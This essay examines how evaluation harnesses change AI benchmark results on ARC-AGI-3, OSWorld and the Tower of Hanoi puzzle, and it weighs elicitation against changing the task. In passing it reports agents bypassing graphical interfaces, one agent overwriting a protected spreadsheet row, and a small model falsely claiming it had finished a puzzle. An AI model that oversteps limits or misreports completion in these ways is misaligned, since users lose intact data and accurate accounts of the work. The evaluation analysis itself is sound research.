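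On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes). OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent comes from the semi-private games, so it differs from the 38.3 per cent score in both the games and the harness used. The Decoder reported the 38.3 per cent result as OpenAI's claim that Sol beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. However, *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates from ARC Prize's results that Opus 5 had scored 40.7 per cent on the public games in the official harness, without either setting.

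### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only what the model writes in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores and costs for the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model should reason before it answers.

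| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two best scores come from different effort levels, but when the levels match, the gap is still at least 35.9 points. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so the small differences among the Adapter scores may be noise, but a gap this large at all six levels is very unlikely to be. Extra computing doesn't explain the Adapter's higher scores, because it cost less at every level and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort that both harnesses solved.

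With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above the same model's best score in the Standard harness, and concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning setting. That is true of these runs, but Astra may still have worked things out in its visible replies.

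This may explain why Astra did twice as well in the Standard column with no reasoning effort as with low effort. If switching off private reasoning leads the model to put more of its working in the visible reply, the Standard harness preserves that working. ARC Prize does not report a test of this explanation. If the model produced little private reasoning with no reasoning effort, the Adapter had little to retain, and most of its 61-point gain at that setting must have come from something else. The obvious candidate is summarising old history instead of dropping it.

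Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did so without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. A comparison on the Adapter would need Sol's score on the semi-private games with the same settings. OpenAI's figure of 38.3 per cent can't be used for this because it comes from the public games.

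The Next Web also argues that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But the article notes that any developer can use the features involved, so a customer who pays for Astra through OpenAI's interface can use them with the model.

### Which part of the memory matters

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) measured their effects separately for a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games by changing the Standard harness into the Adapter one step at a time. The Standard prompt includes an invitation to put anything worth carrying forward in the reply. The Adapter's prompt does not, so Lencevicius treated the invitation as a component too.

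| Old history | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Replacing the dropped history with a summary closed 86 per cent of the gap without sending back any private reasoning. This is consistent with the Astra run with reasoning effort set to none. ARC Prize could offer summaries as a compromise to every provider on equal terms, since a harness can ask any model to summarise its own history.

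The other steps are less certain. Each score comes from one counted run per game, and Lencevicius chose games where the Adapter was already known to help. In the third row, one game's counted run scored 18.1, but it replaced an earlier run that scored 71.4. With the earlier run, the row's mean would be 49.7. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58.2 and 18.1.

His second experiment is simpler and has a much larger sample. A model sees a fact early in an episode and needs it later, after the harness has dropped the message that contained it. When the model could look the fact up again, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna succeeded in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 15, close to chance. Inviting it to take notes raised the success rate only to 28.5 per cent. The notes contained the fact in 21.5 per cent of episodes, and the model always used it in those,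 so its weakness was in deciding what to write down.

In ARC-AGI-3, the most valuable things to remember are conclusions, such as what a certain tile does. A player who loses one can often recover it by experimenting again, but each experiment uses actions, which lowers the score.

Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised Sol's score much further, also in steps. Their harness, VISTA, shows the model pictures of the game instead of text grids, stores every frame, and lets the model look back at any earlier one. Each VISTA row in the table adds to the setup in the row above. All scores are for Sol on the public games.

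| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, text grids | 13.3 |
| OpenAI, retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| VISTA step 1: official harness with pictures | 47.3 |
| Step 2: higher limits on actions and time | 51.7 |
| Step 3: continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8 |
| Step 4: two note files and advice to build a model of the game | 70.1 |
| Step 5: stored frames that the model can inspect | 94.1 |
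| Step 6: exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.0 |

Han and colleagues take the first step as evidence that visual input is important. But in their later test, the complete VISTA harness scored about as well with text in place of pictures. A picture takes about 308 tokens and a text grid about 4,000, so many more turns may fit in the model's context with pictures. Part of the 34-point gain from pictures could therefore come from the extra memory.

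Step 2, by contrast, changes the task because it changes what the player may do. ARC Prize normally stops a model that uses five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, whereas VISTA allows up to 2,000 actions per game. This change added only about four points.

### Whether keeping notes belongs to the task

One reason to treat retained reasoning and compaction as elicitation is that both are general settings. OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, and trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. Neither setting gives the model information about any game, so it still has to explore, discover the rules, identify the goal and plan. When one general setting fixes a model's forgetting across many games, that forgetting resembles what METR calls a spurious failure. Astra's gain also appeared on hidden games, so nobody outside ARC Prize could have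 adjusted the settings to suit them.

The human baseline strengthens this case. People who played the games remembered what they had just been thinking but, according to ARC Prize, had no scratch pad. The Standard harness gives the model a written record but doesn't let it keep its earlier thoughts. If the aim is to compare a model with those people, the Adapter looks like the closer match.

ARC Prize gives two reasons for keeping the Standard harness. The first is that providers are easier to compare when every model has the same interface. The second is that the harness supplies all the information a player needs but leaves the model to decide what to preserve, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games this way. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Picking out what matters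 from a long record is a skill, and Lencevicius's experiment with the lost fact shows that a model can do it badly. Astra did it well in the Standard harness, where it recorded coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own.

Still, a very capable system might succeed under a handicap that isn't part of what the test is meant to measure. A strong chess player can probably win some games blindfolded, but a blindfold tournament measures memory as well as chess. ARC Prize's four components don't mention keeping notes. One could count note-keeping as part of modelling, on the ground that a good model of a game is compressed, but then the Adapter tests it too, because a summary also has to leave things out.

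Using an identical interface for every model is not completely neutral. A model that has learned to do most of its thinking privately loses more when the harness discards private reasoning than one that writes its thinking into the reply. The Adapter, however, makes outside checking harder. The reasoning it preserves is hidden from ARC Prize, and the features it uses differ between providers, so a difference between two companies' Adapter scores may reflect their conversation-management software as well as their models.

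The Adapter is elicitation if the claim is that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people do, so the score with the Adapter is the relevant one. If the claim is that Astra can do this while relying on notes it has chosen to write, the Adapter changes the task, and the best result is 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize published both scores with labels, so readers can choose the one that fits the claim.

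That decision moved away from the foundation's original position. The benchmark's paper said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness. But any test that takes hundreds of moves needs some rule about which history to send, even if the rule is just to drop the oldest messages. The paper also predicted that good harness ideas would be built into the providers' own interfaces, as prompting a model to reason step by step had been. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that prediction. According to the vendor blog Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has since distinguished harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general settings available to all users of a provider's interface.

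### Harnesses that people build for the games

ARC Prize excludes custom harnesses from its official scores. Its paper distinguishes preparing for particular public games from preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by writing strategies for them into the prompt. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Results from custom harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, where teams report their own scores. ARC Prize reviews these submissions lightly and verifies only a few. To be verified, a submission must be open source, and its scores on the public and semi-private games must be within 15 points of each other.

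*ARC-AGI-3* cites a harness from Duke University as evidence for excluding custom harnesses. Researchers developed harnesses on three games and then tried them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the Duke harness and 97.1 per cent with it on a variant of the game TR87, but 0 per cent either way on BP35. The paper concludes that performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones.

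These two results don't support so strong a conclusion. TR87 was not one of the three development games, so the gain on it is transfer to a new game. BP35 may have been too hard for the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests of two newer models on BP35, and neither scored above 9 per cent in any of eight setups. The Duke figures do show that the size of a harness's effect can vary enormously between games, so an average over a few favourable ones would be misleading.

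The same Duke researchers built PRO-LONG, which lets a model write and run its own code during a game. When ARC Prize ran Astra in it, Astra wrote different tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added combat rules, modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code.

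Code can do part of the work that these games are meant to test. Once a program simulates the rules correctly, it can search through thousands of possible action sequences without using any actions in the game, and this search does much of the planning. The model must still discover the rules and write the simulation. If it also writes the search program, the credit for planning belongs to the whole system, including the model. If a person wrote the search program in advance because search works well in these games, some of the credit belongs to that person.

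*Schema* (2026) compares a specialised harness with Claude Code and Codex, ordinary coding tools that let a model keep notes and run programs but were not made for the games. At maximum effort, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 14 of the 25 public games in its ordinary coding tool, and OpenAI's Sol completed 15 in its own. Both completed all 25 in the specialised harness, and neither completed more than six in the official one. General tools thus account for a good part of the improvement in completed games, but the last ten or so required a harness designed for the games.

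Commercial announcements tend to leave these differences unclear. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* promotes a software kit for building agents and reports a score of 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16 per cent. The post doesn't name the set of games, but it mentions 25 games, and only the public set has that many. The official score comes from the semi-private set. Opus 5 averaged 40.7 per cent on the public games in the official harness, so the gain on the same games is about 59 points rather than 70.

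Strands Agents calls this the same minimal harness that developers use in production, but the published code wraps the general kit in a program written for ARC-AGI-3. That program, whose method comes from PRO-LONG, keeps the board and a log of the game in files and runs lists of game actions. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 can complete the public games when it has code, files and a suitable program around it, but it provides little evidence of how well the kit would do on a new kind of task without that program.

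ARC Prize's paper says the public games are materially easier than the semi-private ones, but its testing policy says they are harder and that scores should be higher on the semi-private set. Sol and Opus 5 both did better on the public games in the official harness, which supports the paper.

VISTA fits neither of Chollet's categories neatly. Researchers who could study the public games built it, and Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on those games with it. ARC Prize objects that custom harnesses raise scores on ARC-AGI-3 without helping anywhere else. But Han and colleagues also tried VISTA, with minimal adaptation, on 44 browser games from two other collections and on a set of visual tracking puzzles. Sol did substantially better with VISTA than with minimal harnesses on both collections and on the puzzles. Being able to look again at earlier pictures seems to help in visual tasks generally.

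### Harnesses that models improve themselves

The objection that people did part of the work is much weaker if a model builds the extra tools itself. Wang and colleagues let models revise their own harness while playing each public game. They started from a version of VISTA without its notes and gave each setup 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 per cent with the fixed harness, 59.3 when it could keep and revise notes, and 77.5 when it could also write new tools and instructions. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2.

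Memory therefore accounted for about half of Opus 4.8's improvement and less than a third of Terra's. Wang and colleagues report the best score in each run and say that agents in their game experiments receive continuous feedback such as scores. According to OpenAI, models taking the benchmark can see which level they are on but not their score. If the agents saw their ARC score, they had information that the official test withholds.

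These improvements were specific to the game in progress. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands, the same researchers let models develop a harness on 45 tasks and then tested it on 34 others. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after.

Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether harness revisions based on some ARC-AGI-3 games also help on others. Each model wrote a complete harness, played five public games with it, studied the record and revised the harness twice. The researchers tested every version on the other twenty public games. Across 27 attempts, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games the model had learned from and by 2.8 points on the other twenty. The 95 per cent interval for the gain on the other twenty runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4, so the average benefit on new games may be zero.

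About two-thirds of the apparent improvement thus did not carry over to games that were not used in the revisions. Lehmann and Vahdati measured this loss for revisions made by models, and it could be smaller or larger for harnesses designed by people. The studies that report near-perfect public scores for the human-designed harnesses include no comparable check on hidden games. VISTA's code is public, so ARC Prize could run it on the semi-private set as a check.

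## Using a terminal in a test of graphical computer use

Some of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses let the model write and run code. In OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, the machine already has a tool for this. Each task uses an ordinary Linux desktop with a terminal, a window where the user types commands instead of clicking on buttons and menus.

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024. *OSWorld* (2024) describes it as an environment for open-ended tasks that can involve any application. The agent (the model and its scaffold) gets a written instruction and a virtual machine, sometimes with a document already open. It observes the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the machine, such as whether a file has the right contents, but not how the agent got there. According to XLANG Lab's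 *OSWorld* page, people completed 72.36 per cent of the 369 tasks, while the best model at release completed 12.24 per cent. The models struggled mainly with finding the right place on the screen and knowing how the programs work. Partly for that reason, people tend to read OSWorld scores as a measure of how well a model operates a graphical user interface (GUI).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, checked how far the tasks support that reading. One author judged whether each task could be done with only a terminal, whether commands and scripts could replace much of the intended clicking, and whether the task had serious errors. The other gave a second opinion on a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

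About 15 per cent of the tasks need only a terminal. In another 30 per cent, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. About 10 per cent have errors that make them invalid. In one, the answer key gives the wrong result for a calculation.

The first two figures describe what agents could do rather than what they did. Some of the terminal-only tasks also explicitly ask for the terminal, such as one about force-quitting a frozen program from the command line. But Epoch AI saw many agents edit spreadsheets with Python packages, and agents with code tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those limited to the GUI. Claude Sonnet 4 installed such packages even when its scaffold had no code tool. Epoch AI did not count how often this happened.

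### Filling the gaps in a spreadsheet

In one OSWorld task, the agent starts with an open spreadsheet and has to fill every blank cell in a block of four columns and 30 rows with the value from the cell above. To do this by clicking, the agent finds a blank cell in a screenshot, clicks on the cell above it and copies the value. It then clicks on the blank cell, pastes, and checks in a new screenshot that the value landed in the right row. It repeats this for every blank cell, then saves the file. The spreadsheet program has quicker methods, but the agent has to know about them and find them in the menus.

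To do the same task by script, the agent finds out which file is open and runs a few lines of Python. In each column, the script copies the value above into each empty cell, working from top to bottom so that gaps of several cells fill correctly. The checking script then finds the same values in the file.

An agent that completes a spreadsheet task by clicking has to read small details in an image, aim the mouse, notice whether an action worked and keep its place through many repetitions. An agent that writes a script has to know how to program and use a spreadsheet library. The script replaces the repeated clicks, much as a short program can replace a long list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With either method, the agent has to understand the instruction.

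An employer who just wants the gaps filled has no reason to object to the script, which is faster and less likely to put a value in the wrong row. If the claim is that the agent can get office work done, banning the terminal would add what Messick called irrelevant difficulty. The agent also thought of the script itself, so nobody has done part of the work for it. But an employer who wants to use the agent with an old accounting program that can only be operated through its windows needs to know whether the agent can see and operate a screen, and the script avoids nearly everything that makes this hard. Allowing the terminal is therefore fair when testing whether the agent can do office work, but not when testing whether it can operate a screen, even though the instruction, the file and the grader are identical.

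### The same tasks by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents using a graphical user interface (GUI) with agents using a command-line interface (CLI) on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. Both kinds of agent had the same goal, starting state and verifier, a program that checks the final state. The instructions described only the result, without naming menus or commands. A difference in scores therefore cannot come from one side having easier goals, a better starting point or a more lenient grader.

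The GUI agents could use only the mouse, keyboard and screenshots, and they were instructed in the prompt not to open a terminal, even by clicking on it. The command-line agents had to work through a library of "skills", ready-made commands for each application. They could use the terminal to inspect files but not to edit them directly. These rules were also in the prompt, so the comparison relies on the agents obeying them.

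The best GUI agent passed 59.1 per cent of the tasks and the best command-line agent passed 48.2 per cent, but they used different models. The gap was much larger when both agents used the same model.

| Model | GUI | Command line, original library | Command line, extended library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | not run |
| GPT-5.5 | not run | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | not run |
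| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | not run |

These results don't mean that a terminal would lower a model's OSWorld score. Zhou and colleagues barred the command-line agents from editing files directly so that the agents could not bypass the applications by writing their own code. This restriction would have ruled out the spreadsheet script, which OSWorld allows.

Using the same verifier for GUI and command-line agents can also favour one of them. One task asked for a sphere labelled "Planet" in FreeCAD, a design program. The command-line agent made the sphere but also gave it the internal name "Planet". The verifier checked for the internal name "Sphere", which the GUI assigns automatically but the instruction never mentioned.

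The results also depend on the choice of tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026), the collection from which Zhou and colleagues drew most of their tasks, reports a much smaller gap on 343 tasks suited to both routes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0 per cent by GUI and 67.2 per cent by command line, but the command line took less than a quarter of the time. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 phone tasks chosen to suit the command line, such as filtering many items by several conditions, and every command-line agent beat every GUI agent. Neither route is better in general, so an average score partly reflects which tasks the designers included.

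### Extending the command library

The library caused many of the command-line failures. In Audacity, a sound editor, the agents could not reliably add chapter labels because the library had no dependable command for it. Zhou and colleagues attributed 93.8 per cent of 80 failed runs by GPT-5.5 to missing or faulty skills. By their count, the original library could satisfy only 37.6 per cent of the verifiers' checks.

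The researchers then had GPT-5.5 read the verifiers' code, list the checks that the library could not satisfy, and write or repair the commands needed to pass them. People approved each stage. The new library could satisfy every check, and GPT-5.5's score rose from 48.2 to 69.3 per cent.

Part of this is elicitation. A model without a working command for adding a label will fail however capable it is, and a new label command works on any Audacity project. GPT-5.5 also still had to choose and combine the commands in the extended library, and it failed almost a third of the tasks even though the library made it possible to pass every check.

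However, the graders' code determined which commands were added to the library. In ordinary use, an agent has no library built around the exact checks its user will later make. METR separates development tasks from test tasks to prevent this kind of fitting. The 69.3 per cent is therefore good evidence that the library had been holding the model back, but poor evidence of how well the agent would do on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues likewise call the result a diagnostic upper bound. That is slightly too strong, because scores fell on documents and spreadsheets, so a better library might score higher. A cleaner test would build the library from the applications' manuals, or build it from half of the tasks and measure it on the other half.

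They also gave the GUI side extra help by rewriting the instructions for 176 tasks to include the menu paths and the order of steps. METR would count this task-specific advice as a change to the test. GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent, a difference of one task. Not knowing the procedure was evidently not its main problem on these tasks.

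### The permitted route in later versions of OSWorld

XLANG Lab revised the benchmark in July 2025, and its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 corrections, most of them to the grading scripts. Some instructions now restrict the method, for example by asking for an image edit that uses only GIMP's built-in features. In other places the revision allows more methods. XLANG Lab had marked a task about changing the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, until models did it by installing an extension. The benchmark still has no general ban on the terminal, and Epoch AI's audit covers a version released after these corrections.

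The leaderboard instead records which tools the scaffold provides. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, has separate columns for code actions and for the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen. Claude Fable 5 has the best result among models that use neither, at 86.0 per cent, compared with 90.2 per cent for the best result on the full board.

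An agent with "no code actions" can still use a terminal by opening one with the mouse and typing commands. But Epoch AI's percentages limit how much this could matter. Even if Fable 5 used scripts to pass all of the 45 per cent of tasks where they help, it must have earned another 41 points from the remaining 55, which means passing about three-quarters of the tasks that depend mainly on the GUI. By the same calculation, the top score in July 2025, 60.8 per cent, shows only that the agent passed at least 29 per cent of those tasks. These figures are rough, because the audit's percentages are approximate and an agent may find shortcuts that Epoch AI missed.

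*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, much longer than those in the original benchmark. It makes operating the GUI "the central object of evaluation", a narrower aim than the original's. But it still grades the final state, with an average of 27 checks per task. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its budget on code, file operations and direct requests to other software, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between such methods and the GUI. In about a third of these two models' 216 runs, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see.

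The bypass did not always make the work easier. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the required approvals.

Yuan and colleagues treat bypassing the interface partly as a safety problem. They also studied runs from three models to see whether each agent had faced a task's intended difficulties. One booking task, for example, has a pop-up that moves between the screenshot and the click. If an agent takes a shortcut past a difficulty, they label that difficulty "untested". The labels don't change the score, but they show which successes support a claim about using the screen.

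The best model in June completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in full. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 now leads with 44.33 per cent, and with 77.67 per cent when partial credit is counted. Both models used a setting that allows several actions per step. In June this setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by about two points, so it is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

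Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page records the tool setting for every run, but that setting is an unreliable guide to what an agent did. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which adds a separate channel for terminal commands, describes the official baselines as typically relying only on GUI actions. Yet terminal commands made up 24.7 per cent of the actions that Yuan and colleagues recorded, almost as many as mouse clicks. To measure how well a model uses a graphical interface, an evaluator could run the same 108 tasks under Zhou and colleagues' rule against opening a terminal, and check the recordings for violations.

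## Tower of Hanoi with a program in place of a list of moves

A short program can replace tens of thousands of moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, just as a script can replace clicks in OSWorld. In June 2025, after researchers at Apple published a test that accepted only a list of moves, people publicly disputed whether a language model that writes the program instead has solved the puzzle.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles. They chose puzzles over the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the benchmark problems in training, and because nobody can raise the difficulty of those problems by a known amount. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured checkers swap places.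 In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Adding disks, checkers, people or blocks makes a puzzle bigger without changing its rules. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, in most cases with up to 64,000 tokens of output, and a simulator checked every move.

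The reasoning models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On all four puzzles, their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they also began writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

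### Why n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves

The n disks start on the leftmost of three pegs, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack to the rightmost peg, moving one top disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Let T(n) be the smallest number of moves that does this. The largest disk has to move at least once, and it needs an empty peg to land on. Before its first move, the other n − 1 disks must therefore all be on the remaining peg, which takes at least T(n − 1) moves. After its last move they are again together on one peg, and putting them on top of it takes at least another T(n − 1). A player who moves the largest disk only once needs no more than this, so

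T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

Adding 1 to both sides shows that T(n) + 1 doubles with each extra disk. It equals 2 for one disk, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

The same argument, written in the programming language Lua, is a program that prints the moves:

```
function solve(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
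  solve(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print("disk " .. n .. ": " .. from .. " to " .. to)
  solve(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
solve(15, 1, 3, 2)
```

The function calls itself to clear the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and calls itself again to put the smaller ones back on top. To solve the puzzle for three disks instead of fifteen, a programmer changes one number in the last line.

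### Whether the answers were too long

Within days, Opus and Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiment. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's Claude Opus, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They argued that the longer answers exceeded the models' output limits, that some of the river crossings had no solution, and that models did well at Tower of Hanoi when asked for a program.

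An output limit has nothing to do with reasoning. If a model works out every move but has room to write only half of them, raising the limit is clearly elicitation. The objection therefore depends on whether the answers fit within the limit.

Opus and Lawsen assumed five tokens per move and a format that repeats the whole list at every step, which gives about 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens, or roughly 325,000 for eight disks. But Apple's prompt asked for a complete list in the final answer and whenever the model explored a possible solution in its reasoning, not after each move. The formula also doesn't give the limits that Opus and Lawsen derive from it. It allows six disks with 64,000 tokens, where they give seven or eight, and seven disks with o3-mini's 100,000, where they give eight.

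A corrected version of the reply assumes ten tokens per move and a single list of moves. On that basis, eight disks take 2,550 tokens, ten take 10,230, twelve take 40,950 and thirteen take 81,910. A budget of 64,000 tokens is too small for thirteen disks, and could be too small for twelve if the model writes out more than one attempt, but it is enough for 25 complete lists for eight disks. The corrected reply acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit.

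Two other observations support this. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) repeated the quadratic formula but then ran puzzles of up to eight disks with only 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. In Apple's data, the first wrong move with ten disks typically came around move 100 of 1,023, long before space could run out. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of such an error. The small model Qwen3-4B tried an illegal move at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, made more invalid moves, and announced at move 63 that it had finished, although seven disks need at least 127 moves.

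Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks. The objection was correct for those puzzles, but not for the sizes at which accuracy collapsed.

A model may also stop listing moves because the full list would be tedious. Opus and Lawsen quote one that wrote "The pattern continues" and added that it would stop there to keep the answer short. METR would call this a spurious failure if adding a request for every move to the prompt fixed it. Stopping for this reason can explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move.

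According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke full of errors, and Kellogg (2025) quotes him as saying he had intended it as "obvious satire". Many people took the reply seriously, and its objection about river crossings did deserve serious consideration.

### River crossings with no solution

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for when a crossing is possible. With N pairs and a boat for k people, a solution exists if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take five pairs across but not six. Apple used a boat for three for every puzzle with four or more pairs, so every model was bound to score zero from six pairs upwards.

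Removing these puzzles repairs the test without making the others easier. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, and pointed out that their models had already mostly failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Opus and Lawsen claim that models lost marks for correctly recognising that a puzzle had no solution, but they don't cite an answer in which a model did this.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable crossings, ten times each. It had little trouble with two-person boats, including in the three-pair puzzle that Apple's models failed to solve. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, it reliably got 100 pairs across.

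That last result is weak evidence of planning ability, because the puzzle is easy when four people fit in the boat. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, with nobody ever separated from their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. Replacing Apple's impossible puzzles with these would therefore change the task as well as repair it. The result is still useful for the argument about length, because it shows that a model of that generation could write nearly 200 correct steps when each step follows a simple pattern.

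### What the program leaves out

In their own test, Opus and Lawsen asked for "a Lua function that prints the solution when called" for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. They give no success rates and admit that they ran too few trials for a reliable sample. They describe these as the same models Apple tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was. The result is still easy to believe, because writing this function is a standard exercise for beginning programmers.

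The versions of the puzzle ask for different things:

| What the model must produce | Find the procedure | Carry it out | Track the disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of moves | Yes | Every step | Yes |
| List of moves, algorithm supplied | No | Every step | Yes |
| One move per request, position shown | Yes, unless supplied | One step at a time | No |
| Program | Yes, or recall it | No | No |

A model asked for a program instead of a list of moves doesn't have to carry out a long procedure exactly. It only has to write a short recursive procedure, which it can derive or remember. If the examiner wanted to measure execution, this change is what school testing calls a modification.

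The algorithm Apple supplied was the same recursion in pseudocode. So Apple's models had, in effect, the answer to Opus and Lawsen's question, and they still could not write out the moves. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that a model can know a procedure but be unable to carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps. They also make it less surprising that supplying the algorithm didn't help, because models that can already write the algorithm gain nothing from being shown it.

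Shojaee and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the experiment on Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. Supplying an algorithm did not help there either. However, their Checker Jumping algorithm tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search. This makes the experiment a weaker test of pure execution than the one on Tower of Hanoi, where the recursive algorithm determines every move.

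A small error rate per move can be enough to make a model's success rate collapse as disks are added. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect list is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. That is 73 per cent for five disks, 8 per cent for eight, and about one in 29,000 for ten. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar effect in small models trained on puzzles of up to eight disks. On twelve disks they got at least 99.75 per cent of tokens right, yet their success at complete solutions varied with the random training seed.

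Apple's data don't fit a single constant error rate, because some models went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. It then failed completely at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2 per cent with ordinary sampling. This rules out sampling as the main cause but not accumulated errors, since a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

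### Whether the program is better evidence

Lawrence Chan of METR argues, as The Decoder reports, that a model that cannot list more than 32,000 moves but can instantly write a script for them has shown a functional understanding of the puzzle. He also questions judging the language model alone when ordinary chatbots come with a tool for running code. He has a point about understanding, since most teachers would credit a student who wrote the seven lines above with a better grasp of the puzzle than one who copied out 1,023 moves. The program covers every number of disks and shows why the moves work.

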